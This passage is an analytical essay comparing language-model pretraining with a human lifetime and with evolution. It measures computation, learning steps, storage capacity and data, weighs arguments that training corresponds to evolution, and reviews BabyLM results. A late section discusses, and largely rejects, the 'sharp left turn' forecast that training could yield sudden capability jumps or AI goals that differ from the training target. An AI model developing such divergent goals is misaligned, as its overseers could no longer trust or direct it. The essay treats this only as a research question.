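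The match between K2's number of training steps and the number of generations in the human lineage since the split is a coincidence that depends on batch size. Llama 3.1 405B trained on almost the same amount of text in more than a million steps, about four times the number of generations. With batches of 4,096 tokens, K2 would have taken 3.8 billion steps, more than the number of generations since the first neurons, assuming one year per generation.

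A generation also involves far more computation than a training step. Each K2 step took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If 100,000 human ancestors were alive at a time, each with a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, they would perform 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP over a 25-year generation, about six billion times as many as one K2 step.

A population is like a batch in that a larger one is less affected by chance. Chance influences how many children each individual has, so a small population can easily lose a useful gene variant. In a large population the luck averages out, and selection can favour variants that help only slightly. Random differences between examples also average out in a large batch, which makes its estimate of the slope more accurate. In both cases, increasing the size further eventually brings little benefit.

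Selection takes many generations to establish even a clearly useful variant. One whose carriers leave 1 percent more offspring takes about 920 generations, or 23,000 years at human generation times, to spread from 1 percent of a population to 99 percent. Selection can act on many variants at once, but a single generation changes the frequency of each one very little. An optimization step is also small, but it adjusts each weight according to that weight's measured effect on the loss, while an animal's survival reflects the combined effect of all its genes and a good deal of luck.

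The number of steps is also a poor guide to how much each process achieved, since it ranks a young adult above 600 million years of evolution. Pope's figure of 1.2 billion learning steps for a 20-year-old is ten times the number of generations since the first neurons, if generations averaged five years. K2 took far fewer steps than either.

### Which part of evolution to include

Most of the activity in Cotra's total takes place in animals like nematodes. Humans are not descended from nematodes, but she used them as stand-ins for early human ancestors, which were probably about as small. This seems reasonable for the number of operations in each animal, but it seems to overestimate the number of animals, because nematodes are a whole phylum with many species, while human ancestors were only a small part of the animal kingdom at any given time.

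The argument for including other species is that predators, prey, parasites and rivals all affected which human ancestors survived. Ahuja and Schmidt could not find a clear line between relevant and irrelevant organisms, since even microbes may have influenced the outcome. They had the same problem with space and time. Human evolution probably did not need the entire surface of the Earth, but no region is independent of the rest. Some long periods probably contributed nothing to intelligence, even when animals were changing in other ways, but identifying them would require knowing which changes mattered.

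Counting only human ancestors gives a much smaller total. The table below covers the 6.5 million years since the split from chimpanzees, again assuming 100,000 ancestors alive at a time and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain. That rate is too high for the early part of the period, when brains were smaller.

| What is counted | Total (FLOP) | Compared with K2 |
|---|---|---|
| All animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10¹⁶ times |
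| All animals since the split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10³⁹ | 7 × 10¹⁴ times |
| 100,000 human ancestors at a time since the split | 2 × 10³⁴ | 7 billion times |
| One line of ancestors since the split | 2 × 10²⁹ | 70,000 times |

The choice of boundary changes the total by almost twelve orders of magnitude. The last row counts only one parent in each generation, so it leaves out natural selection. Selection requires some individuals to leave more descendants than others, so those that left few or none were also part of the process. The row with 100,000 ancestors is a better minimum for human evolution since the split.

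Starting at the split between humans and chimpanzees has a different weakness, because their common ancestor could already see, remember, find its way and live in a group, while K2 began with random weights. Cotra's starting point is much closer to K2's, since she imagines natural selection beginning with something like a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells. Someone interested only in how humans differ from other apes could still defend starting at the split, but many of the changes since then involve walking, diet or disease and have little to do with intelligence.

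With any of these boundaries, K2's pretraining is much nearer to a human lifetime than to evolution in the number of operations. It used about three times as many operations as a brain performs in 32 years at the central speed, while even the single line of ancestors performed 70,000 times as many as K2. Grok 4's training run equals about 500 lifetimes, and the single line of ancestors equals about 400 such runs, so Grok 4 is roughly halfway between the two in orders of magnitude. If the count includes the other members of the ancestral population, evolution's total is about 40 million times Grok 4's.

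## How much information the genome, the brain and a model can hold

A process can pass on only as much information as it can store, no matter how much computation it used. Finding the combination to a six-digit lock by trial and error may take a million attempts, but the combination contains only about 20 bits of information. Similarly, animals' nervous systems performed something like 10⁴¹ FLOP over the course of evolution, but nearly everything those animals learned died with them. Natural selection stored its results in their descendants' genomes. A training run stores its results in weights, and a person stores them mainly in the connections between neurons.

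### The genome

DNA is a sequence of four chemical letters. Choosing one of four takes 2 bits, and the human genome has about 3.1 billion letters (strictly, base pairs):

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

Everyone inherits two copies, one from each parent, but they are so alike that the second adds little.

Much of this sequence probably does very little. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) reports that less than 15 percent of the human genome is under detectable selection, and cites a study that puts the share at 8.2 percent. At those shares, the sequence under selection holds between 64 and 116 megabytes.

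The true amount could be lower, because even in the selected regions several different sequences can often do the same job, so each letter holds less than 2 bits. It could also be higher, because selection too weak to detect at any one site may still add up across the rest of the genome. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 sites, each with a better and a worse variant. Selection was so weak that the better variant was present only about two thirds of the time, or 0.088 bits of information per site. This added up to 88 bits over all the sites, enough to shift the population far from what chance would produce.

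Researchers have not agreed on how much of the genome's information concerns the brain, because many of the genes that build the brain also build other organs. Informal guesses go as low as one megabyte. If half of the functional DNA affects the brain, the figure is 32 to 58 megabytes.

### A model's weights

Training software commonly uses 16 bits for each weight, so K2's trillion weights would take up 2 terabytes. But small changes to a weight usually make no difference to the output, so the network can store much less than that. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this capacity by training small networks on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random tokens have no grammar or subject matter, so a network can predict them better than chance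 only by memorizing them. The researchers added up the improvement over chance across the training set to get the number of bits stored.

As they made the training set larger, this number rose and then levelled off. A network with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 complete sequences. The overall estimate was about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. At 3.6 bits per weight, K2 can hold

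10¹² × 3.6 bits = 3.6 × 10¹² bits ≈ 450 gigabytes

This is a long extrapolation, since K2 has 50,000 times as many weights as the largest network in the test. Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per weight by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for a different family of small networks trained on random labels. At that rate, K2 could hold 98 gigabytes.

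K2 may not have filled its capacity, either, because it may have trained on much of its text only once. The small networks trained on the same sequences many times, and one that went through 8 million sequences about 250 times each still stored only a little over half of what it could hold. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take a trillion weights and 100 passes over the facts.

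K2 could not have memorized all its training text. Even compressed, the text takes up about 5.5 terabytes, 12 times K2's capacity at the higher estimate. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text, networks memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to rely on patterns shared by many passages. One explanation is that a network with no room left for separate passages can improve only by storing what they have in common.

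### The brain

Researchers have not settled how many bits each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses holds. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, supposes that recording a synapse's strength would take a few bits, and notes that synapses may be too noisy for much precision. If each synapse holds 1 to 5 bits, the brain's capacity is between 12.5 and 625 terabytes.

This leaves out which neurons the synapses connect. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so Zador calculates that a list of 10¹⁴ connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. The list could be shorter if most connections are local, because naming one of 10,000 nearby neurons takes only about 13 bits.

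| Store | Calculation | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Genome, part under detectable selection | 8.2 to 15% of the total | 64 to 116 megabytes |
| Whole genome | 3.1 billion letters × 2 bits | 775 megabytes |
| K2 | 1 trillion weights × 0.78 to 3.6 bits | 98 to 450 gigabytes |
| Brain, strengths of connections | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 to 5 bits | 12.5 to 625 terabytes |
| Brain, list of connections | 10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits | 460 terabytes |

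With any of these figures, the genome can hold the least information and the brain the most. At 3.6 bits per weight, K2 can hold about 580 times as much as the genome, and the brain can hold between 28 and 1,400 times as much as K2. A model would need about 1.7 billion weights to match the genome and about 28 trillion to match the lowest estimate for the brain.

Evolution also kept far less information per operation. It used at least 10³¹ FLOP per bit the human genome can hold, while K2's pretraining used about 8 × 10¹¹ per bit its weights can hold. The comparison is somewhat unfair to evolution, because its total includes the nervous systems of all animals and so also produced millions of other genomes. But even a billionth of that total would be more than ten billion times as much computation per bit as K2 used.

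### How fast selection adds information

Genomes gain information when some animals reproduce and others do not. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* discusses a case in which two parents have 16 children and only two survive. Selecting one in eight provides 3 bits of information, as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions that each halve the options. The gain is smaller if some of the children die by chance.

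Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined the information gained as the negative logarithm of the probability that the same result would have come about by chance. Consider again a gene variant that starts in 1 percent of a population and whose carriers leave 1 percent more offspring. Without this advantage, it would have a 1 percent chance of eventually taking over. Its success is therefore worth

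−log₂(0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits

It takes about 920 generations to spread through nearly the whole population, so the gain is about 0.007 bits per generation.

Many variants can spread at once, but there is a limit. Until every animal has the better variant, some leave fewer offspring than they would with it, and a species can produce only so many surplus young to make up for this loss. Kimura showed that the information gained is proportional to the loss. At the loss he considered typical, a species can gain about 0.29 bits per generation, which is roughly 40 variants like the one above spreading together. He estimated that animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago. In 1995 R. P. Worden derived a similar limit, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation for the part of the body under selection.

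The physicist David MacKay later calculated a much higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a species gains at most about 1 bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation. With sex, the gain is of the order of the square root of the genome's size in bits, or about 79,000 bits per generation for the human genome. Sex helps because it makes siblings very different from one another. If two parents differ at 10,000 sites, and each child has an even chance of getting the better variant at each one, the children will average 5,000 better variants, with a standard deviation of 50. The best half will average about 40 more than that. Without sex, a child differs from its parent only by a few mutations, so selection has much less variation to act on, and most mutations that affect fitness are harmful.

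MacKay's model assumes that each site adds to fitness independently of the others, which Worden considers too unrealistic to apply to any living thing. Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit without this assumption. They measured information by how far selection shifts the likely genetic makeup of a population from what it would be without selection. Their limit is

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

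N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies. It is the population average of *w* × log₂ *w*, where *w* is an individual's expected number of offspring divided by the average. C is about 0.03 if half the population leaves 20 percent more offspring than average and the other half 20 percent fewer.

This limit can be N times as high as Kimura's. Kimura assumed that selection carries a variant through the whole population, and Hledík and colleagues found that much of the cost of selection then goes into spreading the variant quickly, which adds nothing to the final result. Selection that only slightly raises a variant's chance of taking over can gain up to N bits, while the strongest possible selection gains one bit at the same cost.

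With an effective population of 10,000, roughly the usual figure for human ancestors, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could add 6 × 10⁸ bits, about a tenth of the genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. The table applies the different rates to the roughly 260,000 generations since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

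| Rate | Bits per generation | Total since the split |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's typical rate | 0.29 | 9 kilobytes |
| MacKay, mutation only | 1 | 33 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' example | 600 | 20 megabytes |
| MacKay, with sex | 79,000 | 2.6 gigabytes |

The last total is more than three times what the genome can hold, so at that rate the genome's size would have been the limit.

An optimization step can add much more. If pretraining filled K2's weights to 3.6 bits each, the average step added

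3.6 × 10¹² bits ÷ 231,000 steps ≈ 16 million bits

This is about 26,000 times the total for the 600-bit generation and more than 50 million times Kimura's rate. Each weight gets its own correction, whereas a family of 16 children provides only 3 bits.

The gain per step depends on batch size, as does the number of steps. With batches of 4,096 tokens, K2 would have gained only about 950 bits per step, not much more than the generation's 600 bits. K2 gained at most about a quarter of a bit per token it read.

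### Why the genome must contain rules

Zador uses the difference in capacity to draw a conclusion about how genomes build brains. Listing all the brain's connections would take about 600,000 times as many bits as the human genome has. Even the marbled lungfish genome, which is more than 40 times as large as ours, could hold less than a ten-thousandth of the list.

A genome could specify every connection in a very small brain. Naming one of the 302 neurons in *C. elegans* takes about 8 bits, so a complete list of the worm's roughly 7,000 synapses would fit in about 7 kilobytes, which its genome could hold. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

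A large brain has to grow from more general rules. One rule could wire any number of neurons into a grid by connecting each to its four nearest neighbours. Zador's less obvious example is the instruction to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible. Stating it takes only a sentence and the rules of Go, but a network that satisfies it is very complicated. The mammalian cortex may consist largely of copies of one basic circuit, which would greatly shorten the instructions for building it.

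Compact rules can still produce detailed behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a mother of another species still grow up to dig like their biological parents. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of spiders that build webs and whales that swim soon after birth. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, and that innate structure also makes later learning faster. For example, rats have neurons that each become active in a particular place and together form a map of the surroundings. Young rats form such a map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability appears to be innate, but they have to learn the layout of each new place.

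Zador suspects that the genome's small size is an advantage, because it favours general rules over solutions that work in only one situation. Limited capacity had a similar effect in the experiments with real text. He also thinks that training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning, and that "supervised evolution" might be as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning".

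### Two readings of the small genome

One conclusion is that adults must have learned nearly everything they know, because the whole genome could account for at most 0.006 percent of the bits in a brain that holds 12.5 terabytes. Some critics of the evolution analogy rely on this difference. *AI Learning Efficiency* applies the argument to language. The genome has to describe the entire body in about 700 megabytes, while even a Llama model with 8 billion weights needs about 12 gigabytes of memory. People's genes also do not vary with the language they speak, so any inherited knowledge of language would have to work for every language. The essay concludes that humans probably inherit an ability to learn language rather than linguistic information.

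The gap between the Llama model and the genome is smaller than it looks, because the model's weights can hold less information than the memory they take up. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, less than five times as much as the genome. At 0.78 bits per weight, the two are almost equal. The argument that genes are the same for speakers of every language does not depend on these figures and seems stronger than the size comparison.

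The other conclusion is that a few well-chosen rules can make learning much faster. The combination of a six-digit lock takes only about 20 bits to specify, but knowing it saves an average of half a million attempts. Similarly, an inherited tendency to look at faces, or to expect objects to keep existing when out of sight, might take few bits to specify and greatly reduce the experience a child needs. A small genome could then explain much of why people learn so quickly, even if it contains almost none of what they end up knowing.

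Capacity is only an upper limit on what a store contains, so it cannot show how much information the store actually holds. A brain wired as a regular grid could have 10¹⁴ synapses, yet one sentence could describe all its connections. Real brains also use synapses to process signals, and many synapses may hold the same information. K2 can answer factual questions on more subjects than any one person, although its capacity is less than 4% of the lowest estimate for the brain.

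Adults may have learned far less than their brains could hold. If a person permanently kept 10 bits from every waking second, the rate at which Zheng and Meister estimate that people act, they would have about 840 megabytes after 32 years, only slightly more than the genome's capacity. Nobody knows whether the real rate is higher or lower. If it were 1,000 times as high, learned information would far exceed the genome's capacity, but inherited rules could still determine what the person could learn. Experiments like the one with the deer mice are better evidence of how much genes and learning each matter, because they change an animal's upbringing while its genes stay the same.

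## The argument that size puts training nearer to evolution

A training run uses far more words than a childhood, but takes fewer learning steps. The table combines the counts from the earlier sections and adds DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that is larger than K2. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 33 trillion training tokens, 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, and batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. The calculations used for K2 give about 10²⁵ FLOP and at least 350,000 optimization steps for this model.

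| Measure | K2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Childhood to age 12 | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 trillion | 25 trillion | 100 million (14 to 144 million) | None |
| Bytes of text or visual input | 6 × 10¹³ (5.5 × 10¹² compressed) | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ (1.2 × 10¹³ compressed) | 3 × 10¹⁴ (2.5 × 10¹³ to 4 × 10¹⁵) | No estimate |
| Operations (FLOP) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²³ (4 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²⁵) | 10⁴¹ (2 × 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁵) |
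| Learning steps | 231,000 | At least 350,000 | 760 million (6 million or more) | 120 million generations (260,000 to 70 billion) |
| Storage capacity | 98 to 450 gigabytes | 156 to 720 gigabytes | 12.5 to 625 terabytes | 64 to 775 megabytes |

The ranges for evolution are wide partly because the lowest figures for operations and steps start at the split from chimpanzees.

Measured in words, K2's training text equals about 116,000 childhoods and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's about 250,000, roughly five orders of magnitude more than one child's. Some closed models were probably trained on more. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, compared with about 200 million for a person by adulthood. Evolution involved no words, so this measure can't show how close a run is to evolution.

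Counting bytes removes the gap or reverses it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a 12-year-old has received about 300 terabytes through the eyes, nearly five times K2's uncompressed text. LeCun's figures would give about 4,000 terabytes. Most of the difference comes from measurements of guinea-pig retinas, which suggest that each optic nerve fibre carries about 10 bits a second, whereas LeCun assumes 10 bytes. The rest comes from discounting the overlap between what the two eyes see.

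Estimates also differ widely when sensory input is converted into tokens. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), considers the raw bit rate meaningless because so much of the input is predictable, and notes that images and sounds can usually be reduced to a few hundred or a thousand tokens. At a thousand tokens for every waking second, a 12-year-old would have taken in about 200 billion. Patel's range for all sensory experience up to adulthood is tens to hundreds of billions, which would again put K2 well ahead. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that the total would match or exceed a frontier model's text. These estimates are too far apart for sensory input to support a confident argument in either direction.

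Measured in operations, both runs are much closer to a human lifetime than to evolution. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about ten times as many operations as a brain performs in 32 years. Grok 4's run was less than three orders of magnitude above a lifetime and more than fourteen below evolution. The midpoint between a lifetime and evolution, in orders of magnitude, is about 3 × 10³² FLOP. That is roughly 600,000 times the size of Grok 4's run, and reaching it would take more than eight years of fivefold annual growth.

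By age 12, a child has taken about 3,300 times as many learning steps as K2 took in training, using Pope's rate of two updates a second, or 27 times as many at one update a minute. K2's number of steps matches evolution's only if we count evolution from the split with chimpanzees. K2 can store more information than the genome but less than the brain.

### The argument in premises

People who compare training with evolution do not usually claim that the two are close in any of these units. They begin with the gap in words and offer an explanation for it:

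1. A child learns a language from about 100 million words or fewer, while a language model trains on trillions.
2. The child needs so few because evolution supplied a prior.
3. A model starts from random weights, without that prior.
4. The model's extra text therefore does work that evolution did for the child.
5. Pretraining therefore corresponds at least partly to evolution.

The coin example shows how data can replace a prior. If the person with no experience of the coin had also watched the earlier 98 tosses, both people would have given the same chance of another head. On this argument, much of pretraining is like watching those earlier tosses.

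The gap in words between K2 and a child is well established, but not all of K2's extra text substitutes for a prior that evolution gives children. Moonshot could have used about a fifth as much text and reached nearly the same loss, and much of K2's training text covers subjects that no child knows.

The premise about inheritance is more controversial. Linguists were arguing for it long before language models existed, on the grounds that children learn rules they have too little evidence to work out. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026) gives an example from Dutch. Speakers often shorten "dat is" ("that is") to "das", as in "das goed" ("that's good"), but not in "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is"). Children learn the difference even though their parents never explain it. Noam Chomsky's explanation was Universal Grammar, an inborn endowment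 that restricts which grammars a child will consider.

In an informal test, van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro found that Google's Gemini could also tell the two sentences apart. The argument would lead us to expect this if enough text can make up for an inherited restriction. But the evidence is weak, because Gemini may have been trained on linguists' writing about the rule.

The premise is stronger if other explanations of the gap fail. One is that the brain is much larger than any model, and larger networks need less data to reach the same loss. Patel replies that size can reduce the data needed only so far, because scaling formulas add the effects of parameters and data separately. Under the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, even an infinitely large network would need about 420 billion tokens to match the loss of the model with 158 billion parameters and 3.2 trillion tokens.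 That is roughly an eighth as much text, but still more than 3,000 childhoods' worth. The formula comes from much smaller networks, so it may not hold for one as large as a brain.

Another possibility is that children learn language quickly because of what they have already learned about the world. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes this argument about driving. A teenager needs only a few dozen hours of practice, but has already spent almost two decades seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. This knowledge comes mostly from the teenager's own life. Earlier learning explains less of the gap in language, because the 100 million words include everything the child has heard since birth. Even so, a toddler learning the word "zebra" may already have learned to recognize animals without words.

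Gwern doubts that evolution tuned the human brain especially well. The human brain resembles a scaled-up primate brain, and researchers have not found major mutations that would explain human intelligence. Gwern suggests that people generalize well because their brains have far more connections than their experience requires, and that networks trained under similar conditions might do the same. If this speculative proposal is right, a child's advantage comes largely from the size of the brain and the way it learns. Evolution would still have produced that brain, but without storing much knowledge in it.

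The argument also holds only if text can supply whatever evolution supplied. A model might learn from enough text to expect objects to persist. But text did not give K2 a better rule for changing its weights, because that rule stayed the same throughout pretraining. Patel suspects that evolution mainly found good settings and training objectives for the brain, and that the equivalent of adjusting weights happens during a person's life. If so, more text could help a model compensate for a poor learning method, but would not reproduce what evolution did. The main reply is that pretraining also teaches a model to learn from the text in its input, a new way of learning that does not change the weights.

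### Who holds which version

Amodei gave a cautious version of the argument in his February 2026 interview with Patel. He started from the puzzle that models train on trillions of words, but people never see that many. He suggested that language models are closer to blank slates, while human brains start with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore placed pretraining and reinforcement learning between evolution and the learning people do on the spot. He placed in-context learning, which is what a model learns from the text it is processing, between long-term and short-term human learning.

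Amodei treated pretraining as partly like evolution, without equating the two. He acknowledged the difference in data and guessed that it probably would not matter, but said he did not know the full answer.

Karpathy likens pretraining to evolution in what it produces but not in how it works. He told Patel in 2025 that pretraining is "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to reach a starting point with some built-in knowledge and intelligence, from which reinforcement learning can continue. In the same conversation he said he hesitates to draw analogies with animals because developers train models by imitating human text, not by evolution.

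Patel objected that evolution gives people a way to acquire knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that during pretraining a model picks up facts but also develops internal circuits for recognizing patterns and solving problems. He would like to remove much of the factual knowledge and keep these more general abilities. On his account, only part of the training text plays a role like evolution's, and nobody knows how large that part is. A model trained on ten times as much text might mostly have learned more facts.

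Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). He writes that Cotra's unadjusted total for one lifetime seemed too low because people do not start from zero at birth, and that a person's training data includes everything their ancestors observed.

This is a reason to look beyond a single lifetime, but Alexander did not conclude that training is evolution. He treated evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP as an extreme upper limit because he doubted that human intelligence required the evolution of animals such as Australia's marsupials. When he tried his own weights for Cotra's anchors, he raised the weight on evolution from 10 to 20 percent and the weight on a single lifetime from 5 to 20 percent. His remark about data is also too generous if taken literally, because genomes keep almost nothing of what animals observe.

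Buckman goes further and treats gradient descent as the counterpart of evolution, and the data gap is only one of his reasons. Models also have separate training and inference phases, need many examples to acquire a skill through further training, and can suddenly lose old skills when they learn new ones. Buckman thinks these traits, which look strange if training is like a person's learning, make sense if it is like evolution, which comes before an individual's life, takes in new information slowly and can also lose old abilities. His counterpart to human learning is in-context learning, which is quick and can work from a few examples.

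Buckman acknowledges that model size counts against this pairing. Models already have more parameters than the genome has letters, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn. He suggests that developers may be putting more information into weights than evolution put into DNA. One reader replied that the useful part of a model is probably much smaller than its parameter count implies. If so, comparing parameter count with genome size reveals little about either process.

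In the Karpathy interview, Patel made a calculation that seems to support the same pairing, though one of the two quantities it compares does not measure how much the model has learned. He estimated that a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights stores about 0.07 bits for each token of its training text. While in use, the model keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token it reads, or 35 million times as much. This could suggest that pretraining absorbs experience slowly, as evolution does, while in-context learning absorbs it quickly, as people do. But the intermediate results are a temporary workspace, and a single token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits.

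Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro make the most complete case for training as evolution, based partly on size. They compare the possible settings of a network's weights to a varied population, the training text to an environment, and prediction errors to selection pressure. They use this comparison to argue that language models do not refute Universal Grammar. If training is evolution, a model's success shows that a long search can produce something like an inborn endowment for grammar. It does not show that a child could learn grammar without that endowment, as some researchers have argued.

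Their numbers do not support the comparison well. They report that a person would need about 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text, a figure they got by asking ChatGPT, and say that this is close to an evolutionary scale. But 2,855 years is only about 114 human generations, and their own estimate for the evolution of human language is tens to hundreds of thousands of years. K2's text would take a person about 88,000 years to read without stopping, which is within that range. However, that is only one person's reading, while a population of 100,000 would live through 8.8 billion years of individual experience in the same time.

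They also write that a modern model goes through billions of parameter updates, which gives it more "generations" than the whole history of life. The figures for K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro imply only hundreds of thousands of updates, far fewer than the number of generations since life began, so the number of updates is evidence against their version of the argument.

Some of their case does not depend on these numbers. They predict that if training has produced something like Universal Grammar, a trained model should be able to learn an unfamiliar human language from relatively little text, but should struggle, as people do, with an invented language that breaks the rules all human languages follow. Their description of the network's architecture as a "digital genome" is a harder problem for their case. They say the architecture limits what the network can learn, much as Universal Grammar limits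 what a child can learn. If the architecture corresponds to the genome, training would more naturally correspond to the child's learning than to evolution.

A commenter replying to Pope defended the same mapping as Buckman, comparing a model's long training to a history of many lifetimes that matter now only through their effect on how the model interprets its input. The commenter noted that this mapping oddly places learning to predict the world in the evolutionary stage, although people do most of that learning during their own lives. Facts about the world therefore become mixed with the design of the learner.

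### A weak claim and a strong claim

These arguments support two conclusions. The weak claim is that training should be compared with more than a single lifetime, because a person starts with things that a model has to learn. The strong claim is that lessons from evolution therefore carry over to AI, including forecasts that AI will gain abilities suddenly or develop goals that differ from its training target.

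The weak claim depends on the premises about the gap in words, the inherited prior and the random starting weights. It also requires that text can replace at least some of that prior, but not that gradient descent works like natural selection. Similarly, someone who doesn't inherit a house can do the extra work of building an identical one, and that work doesn't have to resemble inheriting. Amodei's and Karpathy's positions and Alexander's remark about ancestors require only this kind of replacement.

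The weak claim also holds even if only some of the extra text replaces the prior. If 99 percent of K2's text taught it facts or was there to make a smaller model perform better, the remaining 1 percent would be about 116 billion words, more than a thousand childhoods' worth. The claim would fail only if children needed no useful prior from evolution, or if text could not supply any of that prior. Experiments that give people and models similar amounts of data, or change their priors, can test this more directly than the counts can.

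The strong claim holds only if training shares the features of evolution that produced the result in question. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes and rejects one version of the claim. Evolution slowly produced human brains, which then gained abilities through learning and culture much faster than evolution could add them. According to the argument, gradient descent will similarly produce an inner process that improves much faster than gradient descent itself, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

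This forecast follows only if training produces an inner process that can keep improving on its own, and if the gains accumulate. In-context learning is fast, but if nothing from a conversation is saved, the model begins the next one with the same abilities. A forecast about goals instead requires that the trained system have goals of its own, and that training leave room for those goals to differ from the training target, as evolution did when people came to want things that usually helped their ancestors reproduce.

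A large number of training tokens does not mean that a model contains an inner learner or has goals. A program could go through all 15.5 trillion of K2's training tokens and only record how often each token follows another. It would have processed as much text as K2, but it would have no inner learner and no goals.

The commenter who replied to Pope therefore defended the strong claim by comparing features. Pope had given several reasons not to learn from evolution's failures, including that evolution is much less intelligent than human designers, has cruder tools, and compensates with small changes over millions of generations. The commenter thought that these reasons largely apply to language models too. Training relies on huge numbers of tiny adjustments, and developers use next-token prediction because it is easy to set up, although they mostly want useful conversation. The commenter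 suggested identifying the features that led evolution to a particular failure, then checking whether training shares them. But the commenter also thought that the same criticisms apply to at least parts of human learning, so these shared features may not make evolution a better comparison than a human lifetime.

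## Experiments on why models need more data than children

The argument from size assumes that models need the trillions of words they train on, and that they need them because they lack the prior a child inherits. Experiments can test both. Researchers have trained models on about as many words as a child hears to find out what the models fail to learn. They have also given networks a prior before showing them any English, and measured how much it helped.

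### Models trained on a child's number of words

Most of the evidence comes from the BabyLM Challenge, which has run every year since 2023. Teams train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and every model is scored on the same tests. The text the organizers supplied in 2023 was mostly speech, but film subtitles made up 31 percent of it and speech addressed to children only 5 percent. By 2025 that share had risen to 29 percent.

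The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair are almost the same, but one is grammatical and the other contains a mistake, as in "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent.

Warstadt and colleagues report that the best entries in the 2023 round outscored Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), the 2024 winner, a network called GPT-BERT, scored 86.1 percent on BLiMP after training on 100 million words and 81.2 percent after training on 10 million. People score only 2.5 points higher than the 100-million-word result. In 2025 some entries roughly matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on the same test.

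These networks started from random weights and came close to human scores after training on one childhood's worth of words, which is evidence against the idea that a network without an evolved prior needs trillions of words to learn grammar. Wilcox et al. (2025), who helped organize the contest, conclude that networks can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-sized body of text, but do not yet learn them in a way that is plausible for a person.

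Children may still be several times more efficient. They know the basic grammar of their language before the age of three, when the average child has heard about 20 million words. The networks also train on the same text many times.

BLiMP probably also makes the networks look better than they are. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) compared a small network called BabyBERTa with much cruder programs that predict each item from the four before it. One program worked with words and another only with parts of speech, and both learned from the same child-directed speech as BabyBERTa. On Zorro, a similar test with simpler vocabulary, one or other of the crude programs beat BabyBERTa on 11 of 23 types of sentence pair. They also won on about a third of the types in BLiMP. BabyBERTa was still clearly better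 on average, scoring 79 percent on Zorro against 63 percent for the word-based program. But a program that looks back only four words has no real grasp of sentence structure, so a model can pass many of these tests without one.

The networks do much worse on tests of other abilities. EWoK tests whether a model can pick the more plausible of two statements in a given situation, such as a physical or social one. The best score in 2024 was 58.4 percent, where guessing would give 50. EWoK may be imprecise at this scale, since *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats it as a secondary test because its scores seem noisier than BLiMP's. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that models also still do worse than both people and the large Llama model on GLUE, a set of tasks that require understanding a passage.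 Another group tested whether models notice violations of the unwritten rules of conversation, such as giving as much information as the listener needs. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million but much worse than children.

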